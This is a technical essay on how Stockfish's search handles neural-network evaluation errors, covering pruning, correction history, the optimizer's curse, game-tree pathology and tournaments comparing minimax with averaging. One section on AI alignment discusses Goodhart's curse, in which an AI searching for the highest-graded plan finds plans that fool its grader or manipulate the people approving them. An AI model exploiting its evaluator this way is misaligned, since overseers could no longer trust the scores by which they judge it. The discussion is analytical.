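Suppose White has just taken Black's queen and the network scores Black as 1,500 units behind. Black recaptures, and the network scores the new position as equal. If White then has no good capture, the search gives the first position a value of 0 instead of −1,500. The score the search uses therefore usually comes from a quiet position, and Stockfish's developers train the network mainly on quiet positions.

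Even so, the network has to score many positions in the middle of an exchange, where overrating the player to move can do more harm than underrating them. A capture can still raise the value if the network's score is too low, but if an error raises the score to beta, the search returns before trying any capture, without correcting the error at that node.

Standing pat also makes the search rely on the network's score when the opponent has threats. If a white knight attacks Black's queen and rook at once, and Black has nothing to capture, the quiescence search returns the network's score without searching White's capture on the next move. The score must therefore already reflect the coming loss. The threat inputs in Stockfish 18 plausibly help most in positions like this.

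Quiescence search also takes shortcuts. After the first two captures in a position, the 2025 code ignores the rest unless they give check, promote a pawn or recapture on the square of the previous move. It also skips captures that lose material according to a quick count of the exchange on the capture square, made without playing the moves. The count ignores checks and in-between moves, as slama.dev points out, so it can also be wrong.

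### Branches that Stockfish skips

*Forward pruning* skips or shortens branches that merely look unpromising, so unlike an alpha-beta cutoff, it can change the result at the root. Stockfish uses it extensively, and most of its forward-pruning rules compare a static evaluation with alpha or beta.

In *null-move pruning*, the engine lets the player to move pass. The rules of chess forbid this, and almost any real move is better than none. If the position still scores at least beta after the opponent has moved twice in a row, a real move would very probably do so too, and the engine returns without trying one. The search after the pass is much shallower than the one it replaces. With *d* plies left and an evaluation *e*, the 2025 code shortens it by

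$$R=\min\!\Big(\Big\lfloor\tfrac{e-\beta}{232}\Big\rfloor,\,6\Big)+\Big\lfloor\tfrac{d}{3}\Big\rfloor+5$$

With twelve plies left and an evaluation 464 units above beta, the depth reduction *R* is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, so the engine searches one ply instead of twelve. It searches a position less deeply when the network scores it higher.

The method fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move worsens the player's position and passing would be better. Zugzwang is common in endings with only kings and pawns, so the code turns the method off when the player to move has no other pieces. When 16 or more plies remain, it also checks the result with a second search that starts with real moves.

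With *late move reductions*, Stockfish searches moves far down the move list less deeply, because they are unlikely to be best if the ordering is good. With twelve plies left, the basic reduction in the 2025 code is about two and a half plies for the third move and nearly five for the twentieth, before many adjustments. If the reduced search returns a score above alpha, Stockfish normally searches the move again at about full depth.

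This second search offers some protection against error selection. If a move looks good only because the network scored one position below it too high, the deeper search replaces that score with scores from positions further on, which may reveal the mistake. Those scores come from the same network, so they may repeat the mistake. A move that scores too low in the shortened search gets no second search in that round.

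*Futility pruning* relies most directly on the network's score. In one form, the engine returns without searching any moves if the evaluation is far enough above beta. In the 2025 code, the required margin grows by up to 110 units for each remaining ply, and the rule applies only with fewer than 14 plies left. With five plies left, an evaluation about 513 units above beta is typically enough to skip the whole branch.

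The other form applies when the evaluation *e* is far below alpha. The engine then skips a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, if roughly

$$e+146+116\,d'\le\alpha$$

where *d′* is the depth that the move would get after its reduction. Suppose White already has a draw elsewhere, so alpha is 0. The network scores another position at −500 for White, but a quiet queen move there would create an unstoppable threat of mate. If *d′* is 2, the left side is −500 + 146 + 232 = −122, and Stockfish skips the winning move.

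In this example the network scored a won position as lost, and because of that score the search never entered the branch that would have corrected it. The network's errors can therefore hide good moves as well as make bad ones attractive, a danger that the 2017 passage does not mention. Averaging wouldn't help the search find the queen move either, since no backup rule can use scores from a branch that the search never entered.

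Pruning a good move is often a temporary error, because later rounds of iterative deepening reach the same position with more depth remaining. Once *d′* is 4, the left side becomes +110 and the engine searches the queen move. The shallow pruning rules don't apply at the root, so every legal move there gets at least a short search. If the engine prunes a good move further down the tree, it usually finds the move late, and whether the delay loses the game depends on how much time the engine has.

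The number of quiet moves that Stockfish tries also depends on the network. With four plies left to search, the 2025 code stops generating quiet moves at the ninth move if the static evaluation has not risen since the same player's previous turn, and at the nineteenth if it has.

The error rate of these guesses is uncertain. The anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* puts the accuracy of futility pruning at 94 to 95 percent and that of null-move pruning at about 99.5 percent, but gives no supporting measurements. The developers are still tuning futility pruning. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0630*, replaced a fixed number in the margin with one that changes gradually between depths 1 and 10.

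### Correction history

Since pruning and standing pat both rely on static evaluations, an error that the network makes in a whole family of positions harms the search throughout the tree. Stockfish tries to measure such errors during the search and subtract them, using a technique called *correction history*. The idea came from another engine, Caissa. Chaly (2024), who wrote Stockfish's version, explains in *@Discord guys* that it records how search results differed from static evaluations for each pawn structure, then adjusts later evaluations of positions with the same pawns. Pawn structures change slowly, so thousands of positions in one search share a structure. There are too many structures to give each its own entry, so the engine chooses entries using a few bits of a numerical key, and unrelated structures sometimes share an entry.

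According to the developers' original note, reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, the engine searches a position and then takes the difference between the result and the static evaluation. It excludes fail-highs produced by a capture, though Chaly describes the filter more broadly as leaving out positions with captures. Neither source gives a reason, but a capture that wins a piece is weak evidence about whether the network misjudges that pawn structure.

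The engine then multiplies the difference by a linear function of the search depth, so that deeper searches count for more, and uses the product to update the entry. A single update could be at most half the largest value an entry can hold. When the network later scores a position with the same pawns, the engine divides the entry by 32 and adds the result to the score. The adjustment could not exceed 32 units, less than a tenth of the 356 units that represent an even chance of winning.

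A file from Stockfish (2026) contains the rule by which an update *u* changes an entry *h*:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+u-\frac{h\,|u|}{1024}$$

The last term shrinks the old value slightly with each update, so recent searches count for more than old ones, and the entry stays between −1,024 and 1,024. Suppose the network scores a position at +100 and a 16-ply search returns +40. The 2025 code multiplies the difference by an eighth of the depth, so the update is −60 × 2 = −120, ignoring some tuning factors added later. Dividing the entry by 32, the original divisor, gives a correction that lowers the static evaluation to 97. If two more searches with the same pawns give the same scores, the entry goes to −221 and then −306, and the evaluation drops to 94 and then 91. Each update is smaller than the last because the engine measures the difference from the corrected evaluation.

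Stockfish's developers accept a change to the search only after testing it in games at a short time control and then at a longer one. The original version won 32,757 and lost 32,299 of 128,672 short games, a gain of about 1.2 Elo. It won 24,626 and lost 24,178 of 97,422 longer games, a gain of about 1.6 Elo. Gains this small are typical of single changes to a mature engine.

The developers have since extended the idea beyond pawns. Shawn Xu added a table indexed by the number of pieces of each kind (*Dev Builds » 20240909-1543*, 2024) and, eight days later, three more tables, including one for major pieces and one for minor pieces (*Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, 2024). Tutkun added a table indexed by the last two moves (*Dev Builds » 20241012-1430*, 2024).

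The corrections also began to influence pruning. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, raised the margin for futility pruning where the correction is large, so the engine prunes less where the network has recently been unreliable. The 2025 code also reduces the search depth of late moves less in such positions. FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, made updates depend on whether the search result was above or below the static evaluation.

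| Change | Short test games | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original table for pawn structures | 128,672 | 1.2 |
| Table for numbers of pieces | 189,472 | 1.0 |
| Table for the last two moves | 310,144 | 0.8 |
| Wider futility margin | 545,504 | 0.7 |
| Different updates for the two directions | 165,184 | 1.1 |

The 2025 code adds up entries for pawns, minor pieces, each side's pieces other than pawns, and recent moves, but no longer has a table for numbers of pieces. If all five entries were at their limit of 1,024 with the same sign, the correction would be 312 units, almost ten times the original cap and nearly the distance from an equal position to an even chance of winning. This must be rare, but the number Stockfish maximises can therefore differ a good deal from the network's output.

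In December 2025, anematode (2025, *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*) made a search's parallel threads share their corrections, so that one thread can use what another has found. The correction tables were still in use in August 2026, when Paprzycki (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*) sped up access to the entries for recent moves.

According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, correction history and other refinements together made the engine significantly better at detecting stalemates and evaluating *fortresses*, positions that the weaker side can hold forever despite a large material deficit. The announcement gives no separate figure for correction history, and its effect on fortresses isn't obvious. If the network scores a fortress at +300, it will probably give about the same score to the positions ten plies later, and then the search finds no difference to record.

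The fifty-move rule is one possible source of a difference between the search score and the static evaluation. Stockfish shrinks its scores as the fifty-move limit approaches, so a search full of aimless moves should return slightly less than the static evaluation, and the correction history table would gradually build up a negative correction. Repetitions could have the same effect. This is only a plausible mechanism, but it shows that correction history can remove an error only if a deeper search with the same network returns a different score.

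Correction history is also a form of averaging. It combines errors from many searches into one number and applies that number to positions that may lie in different parts of the tree. Unlike the averaging in AlphaZero's search, it works on errors that many positions share. Minimax doesn't need correction history to work with a learned evaluator, since the first network beat the handwritten evaluator in 2020 without it.

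### High scores pulled back towards beta

Stockfish departs from pure maximising in one more place. When a score exceeds beta, the 2025 code doesn't return it in full. In the main search, with *v* as the best score found and *d* as the remaining depth, it returns

$$v'=\frac{d\,v+\beta}{d+1}$$

and in the quiescence search it returns the midpoint between *v* and beta. Futility pruning keeps only a third of the excess. With beta at 100 and a score of 180, the results are as follows.

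| Where the score arises | Score returned |
|---|---|
| Futility pruning | 126 |
| Quiescence search | 140 |
| Main search, 1 ply left | 140 |
| Main search, 3 plies left | 160 |
| Main search, 15 plies left | 175 |

The rule exempts forced mates and tablebase wins, whose scores aren't estimates. For all other high scores, it removes more of the excess when there is less search behind the score. This would make sense if shallow high scores often came from evaluator mistakes, though the developers' notes don't mention evaluation errors. Next Chess Move's *Adjust return value in qsearch after fail high* only draws an analogy to futility pruning and a related method. It also reports that stronger versions of the damping did much better in short games and much worse in long ones, so the developers kept the mildest. That version gained about 1 Elo at both time controls, over 212,352 short and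 319,362 longer games.

The damping in the main search gained about 1.4 Elo at both, according to the figures in Next Chess Move's *Adjust best value in main search depending on depth*. It originally applied only away from the principal variation, but the 2025 code no longer has that restriction. Gains this small could have several causes. For instance, more cautious scores in the transposition table might improve later pruning decisions even if the network made no large errors.

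The damped score never falls below beta, so the cutoff still happens. Damping affects the search indirectly, because the transposition table stores the lower score, which the engine may later use as an evaluation or compare with a different beta. Stockfish is therefore not a pure maximiser, but damping differs from the averaging that Silver and colleagues had in mind because it mixes a score with a bound and ignores the scores of neighbouring positions. Scores between alpha and beta pass up unchanged, and the final score at the root normally lies in that range, so an overestimated leaf score on the principal variation can still reach the root in full.

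## Theory: what maximising and averaging do to evaluation errors

How often an overrated leaf's value reaches the root, and how much harm it does there, depends on where the evaluator's errors lie in the tree and how similar they are. In a simpler case with no opponent, someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

People who choose this way should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, which compares options such as investments by estimating their value. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option looks that much better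 than it is. The average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The proof is short. Call the true values *v<sub>i</sub>* and the estimates *v̂<sub>i</sub>*. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *m* the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c-v_c\;\ge\;\hat v_m-v_m$$

because *v̂<sub>c</sub>* is at least *v̂<sub>m</sub>*, and *v<sub>c</sub>* is at most *v<sub>m</sub>*. The right side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left side can't average less than zero. As the proof in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, makes clear, this doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or errors of equal size.

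The inequality is about the gap between the estimate and the outcome. It doesn't imply a bad choice. In the example no choice could have been wrong, since all three options were worth the same. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ with the same errors:

| Δ | Average overrating of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
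| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The middle column comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the article. A mistake in the original simulation had made the curse look much milder, with 0.22 instead of 0.54 at Δ = 1.)

At Δ = 1 the chooser is disappointed by about half a unit on average but still does much better than a random pick, which has an average true value of 0. The chooser picks the best option, worth 1, with probability 0.73. The other two options are worth 0 and −1, so the average true value of the choice is at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

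The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, because the chooser picks an overestimated option whenever there is one. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero.

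### The argument in AI alignment

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, take the optimizer's curse as a warning about any system that searches for highly rated actions. *Goodhart's Curse* explains a term that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined by combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

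Suppose people give a powerful AI a measure *U* that is meant to capture what they value, *V*. Even if *U* is right on average, an AI that looks for the highest *U* will tend to choose options where *U* is higher than *V*. It doesn't need to intend any deception. A more capable AI considers more options and can find rarer and larger errors in *U*, so on this argument the problem gets worse as the search improves.

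Other alignment researchers have applied the argument to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them. If the system searches every possible plan for the highest grade, they expect it to find plans that fool the grader, for instance by manipulating the people whose approval counts. A better grader would still have to withstand a search through all its weak points, so they would rather avoid the design. They don't object to comparing a few sensible plans and choosing the best, because the errors there are usually small.

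*Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the curse leads to a bad choice. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, and the chooser picks a bad action about nine times in ten. A search therefore tends to favour options that the evaluator judges unreliably.

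*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a 2019 LessWrong post, argued that most alignment proposals will fail in this way under enough optimisation. Several readers objected. One pointed out that an optimiser may be disappointed and still get better results than someone who optimises less. Another imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better but never estimates how good either one is. This AI would have no expectations to disappoint, yet it would choose the same options as an AI with numerical scores. Uniform over-optimism wouldn't change the choices either. The author replied that errors could build up over repeated choices, and suspected that something like the curse also applies to pure rankings, but knew of no proof.

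The objection holds for errors that raise every option equally, but not for the dollar example, where an AI that only ranked the options would choose the bad actions just as often. The harm comes from errors that differ between options, particularly if they are larger for the worse ones. *Goodhart's Curse* lists conditions that make the problem milder, including very precise estimates, noise that the options mostly share, and a best option that leads by more than the uncertainty. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly explained when the curse applies.

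Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values have mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value under normal distributions is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v-m)$$

The ten true values in the dollar example have mean −5 and standard deviation 15. The correction lowers a good action's estimate only from $12.3 to $12.0, but it lowers a bad action's from $96 to −$2.8, so the chooser takes the good one. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), an independent paper on multilevel decision trees, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

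Applying the correction requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. Stockfish's network returns a score without a margin of error, so the engine can't apply the formula directly. It prunes less where past corrections have been large, which is a rough substitute. *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a wide enough search would also find any flaws in the prior or in the assumed noise.

### Thirty replies with noisy scores

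In a chess search, unlike in the investor's problem, an opponent also chooses. Suppose White makes a move to which Black has 30 replies, all leading to positions with a true value of 0. The evaluator scores each position with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is one pawn. Minimax takes the lowest score because Black is to move.

| Backup rule | Average result | Standard deviation |
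|---|---|---|
| Minimax | −2.04 | 0.49 |
| Plain average | 0 | 0.18 |

The shift of two pawns is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed. (The forum writer lukeprog, in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook by Russell and Norvig that gives the same figure for 30 options, around twice the standard deviation.) It looks alarming, but if every White move leads to 30 replies of this kind, every move loses the same 2.04 pawns, and

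$$v_A-2.04>v_B-2.04\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v_A>v_B$$

The engine's stated evaluation is then wrong, but its choice is unaffected. Only the random variation around the shift can change the choice. Suppose move A is truly half a pawn better than move B. If the engine compared the static evaluations after A and B without searching the replies, with the same one-pawn errors, it would choose A 64 percent of the time. Minimax over the replies raises this to about 77 percent, and a plain average raises it to 97 percent. Under these conditions, Silver and colleagues' 2017 claim about averaging is correct.

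However, the shift can differ between moves. If Black has five equally good replies to B, minimax lowers B's score by only 1.16, which gives B an undeserved advantage of 0.88 over a move with 30 replies. A move's score also falls further when the errors in the positions after it are larger.

Another ply shifts the score in the opposite direction. If White has 30 continuations after each of Black's replies, again with equal true values, White's choice raises the score after each reply by 2.04 on average, but Black then picks the lowest of the 30 results. After both choices, the score is shifted by about +1.2 and has a standard deviation of about 0.17. An average of all 900 leaves would have a standard deviation of 0.03, so averaging is still more accurate, but the noise in the minimax score has not built up with depth.

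### A reply that wins a piece

Averaging works best when all replies are equally good. Suppose instead that 29 of Black's 30 replies leave the position level and the other wins a knight, worth three pawns. With a perfect evaluator, minimax correctly gives −3, but the plain average is −3/30 = −0.1, the score of a trivial inaccuracy by White.

If the evaluator has the same one-pawn errors as before, and White also has a safe move after which all 30 replies leave the position level, the order of the two rules reverses:

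| Position | Minimax chooses correctly | Plain average chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All replies equal, one move half a pawn better | 77% | 97% |
| One reply to the bad move wins a knight | 86% | 65% |

A plain average can choose the wrong move even without noise, as in the four-leaf tree in the first section. MCTS avoids this by concentrating its visits on Black's best replies. With nine tenths of the visits on the knight win, the average in that tree is −2.7, close to the minimax value.

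Averaging still reduces the noise, even though a single reply now has nearly all the weight. The standard deviation would return to 0.9 if every visit used the same leaf score, but each new visit normally adds a position further down, with its own error. Hundreds of visits below the knight win therefore average hundreds of scores, although some of these come from inferior continuations that pull the average away from the true value. The strongest theoretical case for AlphaZero's search is that it finds the refutation much as minimax does and also averages over the positions that follow.

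A search that averages evaluations can still select for errors, because it uses noisy averages to choose which positions to explore. An overrated position attracts extra visits, which may reveal the error. A commenter on lukeprog's post recommends the same general approach of giving the most scrutiny to the options that look best. Stockfish's deeper second search of surprising late moves has a similar effect.

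### Rare large errors

The 2017 warning was about the biggest errors, which normal errors of one pawn don't quite capture. Suppose instead that the evaluator is perfect except at a small fraction *r* of leaves, scattered at random, where it overrates White's position by five pawns. After White's move, Black has *k* replies that keep the game level, and White then has 30 continuations. The five-pawn error is large enough that White's search will select an overrated leaf even if the move leading there is mediocre.

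For the error to reach the move's score, every one of Black's *k* replies must allow an overrated continuation. Otherwise Black simply picks a reply that doesn't. The probability is

$$P=\big(1-(1-r)^{30}\big)^{k}$$

| Share of leaves overrated | 30 good replies | 3 good replies | 1 good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0 | 1.8% | 26% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 48% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | 96% |

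When there are many good replies and few errors, minimax almost always stops the errors, even with one leaf in a hundred off by five pawns. By the formula, the chance that an error gets through is about 3 in 10<sup>18</sup>. Averaging all the leaves would always let a small part of the error through, 0.05 pawns at *r* = 1 percent.

The last column is more worrying. If Black is in check with only one legal reply, or has to recapture a queen, no good alternative lets Black avoid the overrated leaf. Such forcing lines are common in chess, and static evaluations tend to be worst in them. This fits Stockfish's practice of resolving captures before it relies on a score.

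Searching deeper can then make an error more likely to affect the score. If Black has three good replies at every turn and 1 percent of the leaves are overrated, the chance that the error reaches the score of White's move is 1.8 percent with two further plies, 7 percent with four and 70 percent with six. A deeper search reaches more overrated leaves, and three replies are too few to block all the errors. With 30 good replies at every turn, the chance is negligible at two plies and shrinks further with depth.

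### When deeper minimax decides worse

Around 1980, researchers discovered this kind of deterioration, in which a deeper minimax search makes worse decisions than a shallow one, and called it *game-tree pathology*. It was surprising because chess programs clearly got stronger when they searched deeper. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko quote an early analyst who had hoped to show that backing scores up the tree makes errors less likely and called the actual result disappointing.

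A model with two moves in every position is enough to produce it. Each position is either won or lost for the player to move, and it is lost if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. If wins and losses occur independently, the share *p* of lost positions stays the same at every level when *p* = (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which gives *p* = 0.382.

Let the evaluator mistake a lost position for a won one with a small probability α, and a won position for a lost one with a small probability β. One ply further up, the error rates are approximately

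$$\alpha'\approx 2\beta,\qquad \beta'\approx 0.764\,\alpha$$

A lost position looks won if the evaluator misjudges either of its two successors, hence the factor of 2. A won position usually depends on one good move. In 76.4 percent of won positions only one of the two moves wins, and if the evaluator misjudges the position after that move, the win disappears. (When both moves win, the evaluator has to misjudge both, which is rare enough to ignore.)

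Two plies therefore multiply each error rate by 2 × 0.764 = 1.53. After ten plies an error rate of 0.1 percent has grown to about 0.8 percent. For *b* moves per position the average growth per ply is

$$\gamma=\frac{b\,p}{1-p},\qquad p=(1-p)^b$$

which gives 1.24 for two moves and about 2.6 for thirty. On this model a chess engine that searched 20 plies deep would play almost at random.

Deeper search doesn't make chess programs play worse, so some of the model's assumptions must be wrong for chess. It makes at least five: every position is simply won or lost, the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, the evaluator's errors on those positions are also unrelated, the evaluator is equally reliable at every depth, and no game ends within the search depth.

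Nau (1983) found that pathology also occurs outside mathematical trees, in Pearl's game, where players take turns discarding parts of a board with randomly marked squares. It occurred even though the evaluation function became far more accurate towards the end of the game. But the game is unusual because its marks are random, so you can infer little from the squares left after one move about those another move would have left.

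In chess, the true values of positions that follow from the same position tend to cluster. If White is a queen ahead, for example, most of White's sensible moves keep the win. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, proposed this explanation in 1982, according to Sadikov and colleagues. Nau had also compared two closely related classes of games, one with pathology and one without, and the difference suggested that what matters is how the strength of a position carries over from one move to the next.

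In the small model, two plies of search multiply the error rate by about 2*q*, where *q* is the share of won positions that have exactly one winning move. Errors therefore grow at *q* = 0.764 and shrink when *q* is below one half. When most won positions have several winning moves, the search usually misses a win only if the evaluator makes several mistakes at once.

With 30 moves per position, the true values must cluster more strongly. The two-ply factor becomes 30*q*, which is below 1 only if fewer than one won position in 30 depends on a single move. Chess may not meet that condition, since only-move wins are fairly common in sharp positions. However, the factor of 30 assumes that the evaluator's errors on 30 very similar positions are independent. If its errors cluster as the true values do, a lost position has far fewer than 30 independent chances to be misjudged as won.

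Another explanation, associated with Pearl, relies on games that end early. Checkmate is a fact, so an evaluator can't be wrong about it. In the two-move model, errors stop growing if at least 19 percent of positions end the game, assuming that these are won and lost in the same proportions as the others. Far fewer than 19 percent of chess positions are checkmates, but many lines quickly lead to a lost queen or a forced mate, and evaluators score such positions with little error. A deep search reaches more of these positions than a shallow one.

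A third explanation comes from *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005), which gave positions real-valued scores instead of dividing them into wins and losses. In its model, the positions that a deeper search compares have more extreme and more widely spaced scores, so an evaluation error is less likely to change the outcome. This was enough to remove the pathology, even when the values of neighbouring positions were unrelated. *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006), by the same researchers, used real numbers for both the true values and the evaluator's scores, and its model was not pathological either.

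Their explanation is intuitive. An error of half a pawn can turn a win into a loss only when the position's true value is close to the dividing line, not when it is +4 or −4. A model with only wins and losses and a fixed error rate treats every position as equally close to that line. The trio's Slovene paper *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?") explains the same benefit through neighbouring scores. Because these scores compete, their minimum or maximum has a smaller error than the score of a single position. The 30 noisy replies above show this effect if we ignore the constant shift, with the standard deviation falling from 1 to 0.49 after one ply and to 0.17 after two.

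In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues then examined three influences together: the number of moves per position, the number of distinct values a score can take, and the similarity of neighbouring positions. Stockfish's integer scores are fine-grained, and consecutive chess positions are mostly similar. Both favour minimax, while the large number of moves in chess works against it.

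This literature shows that taking maxima and minima need not amplify error. Its models are less informative about a neural network, because they draw errors at random according to a simple rule, whereas a network's errors depend on what it learned and failed to learn.

### Random scores at the leaves

Minimax can produce useful play even from random evaluations. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluations with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked one ply ahead, as expected, but its strength rose rapidly with deeper search. According to a summary in the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, the program's opponent chose moves at random, and Beal and Smith adjusted the test so that seeing checkmates would not give the deeper program an unfair advantage.

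The reason is that the shift depends on the number of replies. Suppose White can choose between a move that leaves Black 30 replies and one that leaves 5, and every leaf gets an independent random score. White prefers the second move if the lowest of the 35 scores is among the 30 replies to the first. All 35 are equally likely to be the lowest, so this happens with probability 30/35, or 86 percent. The program therefore tends to restrict its opponent without any rule about mobility. At the next ply, the same effect makes it favour positions where its own side has many moves.

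Mobility is a decent guide to the strength of a chess position. A player with more and better-placed pieces usually has more moves, and in the extreme case of checkmate the opponent has none. Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* uses a combinatorial argument to show that, if moves are better the fewer replies they leave the opponent, a depth-two search with random scores beats a depth-one search with random scores.

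A plain average loses this information, because random scores have the same expected average over 5 replies as over 30, so the choice between the two moves would be random. Taking maxima and minima distorts a good evaluator's scores, but it also adds some information about the structure of the game. The benefit for Stockfish is probably small, since a strong network already accounts for mobility, and the same shift in scores may make Stockfish overvalue moves that merely reduce the number of replies.

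### Errors that neither rule removes

Nearly all the calculations so far assume independent errors, and most of averaging's advantage depends on this. A network's errors at neighbouring positions are unlikely to be independent. In the first NNUE design, a full board turns on 30 inputs, and a quiet move by a piece other than the king leaves 29 of them on. An error that comes from how the network combines those 29 inputs will probably recur in the new position.

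Suppose that each of the 30 replies has an error made of two parts. One part is common to all of them, and the other is independent for each. The total standard deviation is still one pawn, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{30}}$$

and minimax a standard deviation of √(ρ + 0.24(1 − ρ)).

| Common share ρ | Shift under minimax | Standard deviation, minimax | Standard deviation, plain average |
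|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.04 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | −1.44 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When half of the variance is common, averaging is only slightly more precise than minimax. When nine tenths is common, the difference nearly vanishes. More visits wouldn't help, because even infinitely many would leave the common part unchanged.

A shared error is harmless if it affects all of White's moves equally, as with the constant shift. It becomes dangerous when only some moves lead to misjudged positions. Suppose White can keep the position open, with a true value of +0.5, or lock the pawns, with a true value of 0, and the network overrates every locked position by 1.5. Let each score also have a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and let Black have 30 equal replies in both cases. Minimax scores the open position at −0.1 and the locked one at +0.9. Averaging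 gives +0.5 and +1.5, so both methods choose to lock the pawns. Black can't avoid the error because every reply leads to another overrated position.

Search depth also matters. If Black can force the pawns open within ten plies and the engine searches 20 plies ahead, the leaves lie beyond the locked positions that the network misjudges. Minimax then ignores the network's scores for those positions, because it uses only the scores at the leaves. An MCTS engine keeps the scores of the positions it passed through. If a tenth of its visits ended in locked positions, 0.15 pawns of the error would remain in its average, although this share falls as the search continues. Minimax may therefore recover faster from an error that the search can refute.

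If nothing forces the pawns open, every leaf the search can reach has the same inflated score, as in a fortress. If an engine must choose between a won ending scored at +2.5 and a fortress scored at +3, neither minimax nor averaging leads it to choose the win.

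## Experiments that compare minimax with averaging

In theory, averaging does better when many replies are about equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent, and minimax does better when a single reply refutes a move. Experiments are needed to find out which matters more in real games. A clean experiment would change only the backup rule and keep the evaluator and the rest of the search fixed. Daniel Shawul came fairly close to this in 2018 with his engine Scorpio.

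### The Scorpio tournaments

Shawul had four versions of Scorpio play one another. Three used MCTS with different backup rules. The minimax version gave each position the score of its best successor. An older minimax version mixed that score with the position's existing score from earlier visits. The averaging version took the mean of the successors' scores, weighted by visits. The fourth version carried out alpha-beta search as a series of *rollouts*, which are walks from the root to a leaf like those of MCTS. It also used null-move pruning and late move reductions.

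| Version | Elo at 20 seconds + 0.1 per move | Elo at 60 seconds + 0.1 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta rollouts | +245 | +303 |
| Minimax | +208 | +208 |
| Minimax mixed with old scores | +42 | −16 |
| Averaging | −493 | −493 |

Each version played about 1,000 games at each speed, and the averaging version scored 3.4 percent in the faster tournament and 4.1 percent in the slower one. It trailed alpha-beta by 738 Elo in the faster tournament and 796 in the slower one, and Shawul concluded that averaging seems to hurt more when the engine has more time. The figures don't quite support this, because the alpha-beta version also prunes differently, so the gap combines the effects of averaging and pruning. The minimax and averaging versions of MCTS were 701 Elo apart at both speeds.

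Shawul soon found two mistakes of his own. First, he had averaged scores in pawns instead of winning probabilities, which gives lopsided positions too much weight. (On the training curve described earlier, with *k* = 400, the mean of 0 and +10 pawns is +5 if you average the scores and about +3.6 if you average the probabilities.) Averaging probabilities narrowed the gap to alpha-beta to about 570 Elo. Second, he had used minimax at the leaves in every version, including the averaging one. When the averaging version used averaging at the leaves too, the gap widened to 800 Elo or more.

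He then ran a larger tournament at the slower speed, with 687 or 688 games per version. He tested each of three backup rules in two versions, one that kept a position's old score and one that discarded it.

| Backup rule | Old score discarded | Old score mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | +425 | −58 |
| Three parts minimax, one part averaging | +321 | −102 |
| Averaging | −672 | −194 |

Alpha-beta rollouts scored +284. According to Shawul, AlphaZero uses the rule in the bottom-right corner, so the relevant gap between minimax and averaging is 619 Elo, not the 1,097 Elo between the two left corners.

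The bottom row is odd, though. AlphaZero's score for a position *s* is the mean of every evaluation made at or below it. Written from one player's point of view, with *n<sub>c</sub>* visits to each successor *c*, that is

$$Q(s)=\frac{\hat v(s)+\sum_c n_c\,Q(c)}{1+\sum_c n_c}$$

Recomputing the mean from the successors alone would drop only *v̂(s)*, one term among hundreds, so the two averaging rules should play almost identically, but in Scorpio they were 478 Elo apart. A likely reason is that Scorpio scores every successor with a quiescence search as soon as the successor is created. If those scores count in the mean, it includes moves that the search never chose to explore, such as moves that give away the queen. In that case the −672, and probably the −493 of the first tournaments, come from a rule that AlphaZero never used.

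Tuning also had a large effect. Between the two slow tournaments, the minimax version went from 95 Elo behind alpha-beta rollouts to 141 ahead. Shawul attributed this to the exploration constant, which controls how readily MCTS tries moves with poor scores. In the second tournament he let it fall from 0.3 to 0.005. He reports no separate tuning for the averaging versions, which could also have gained from it.

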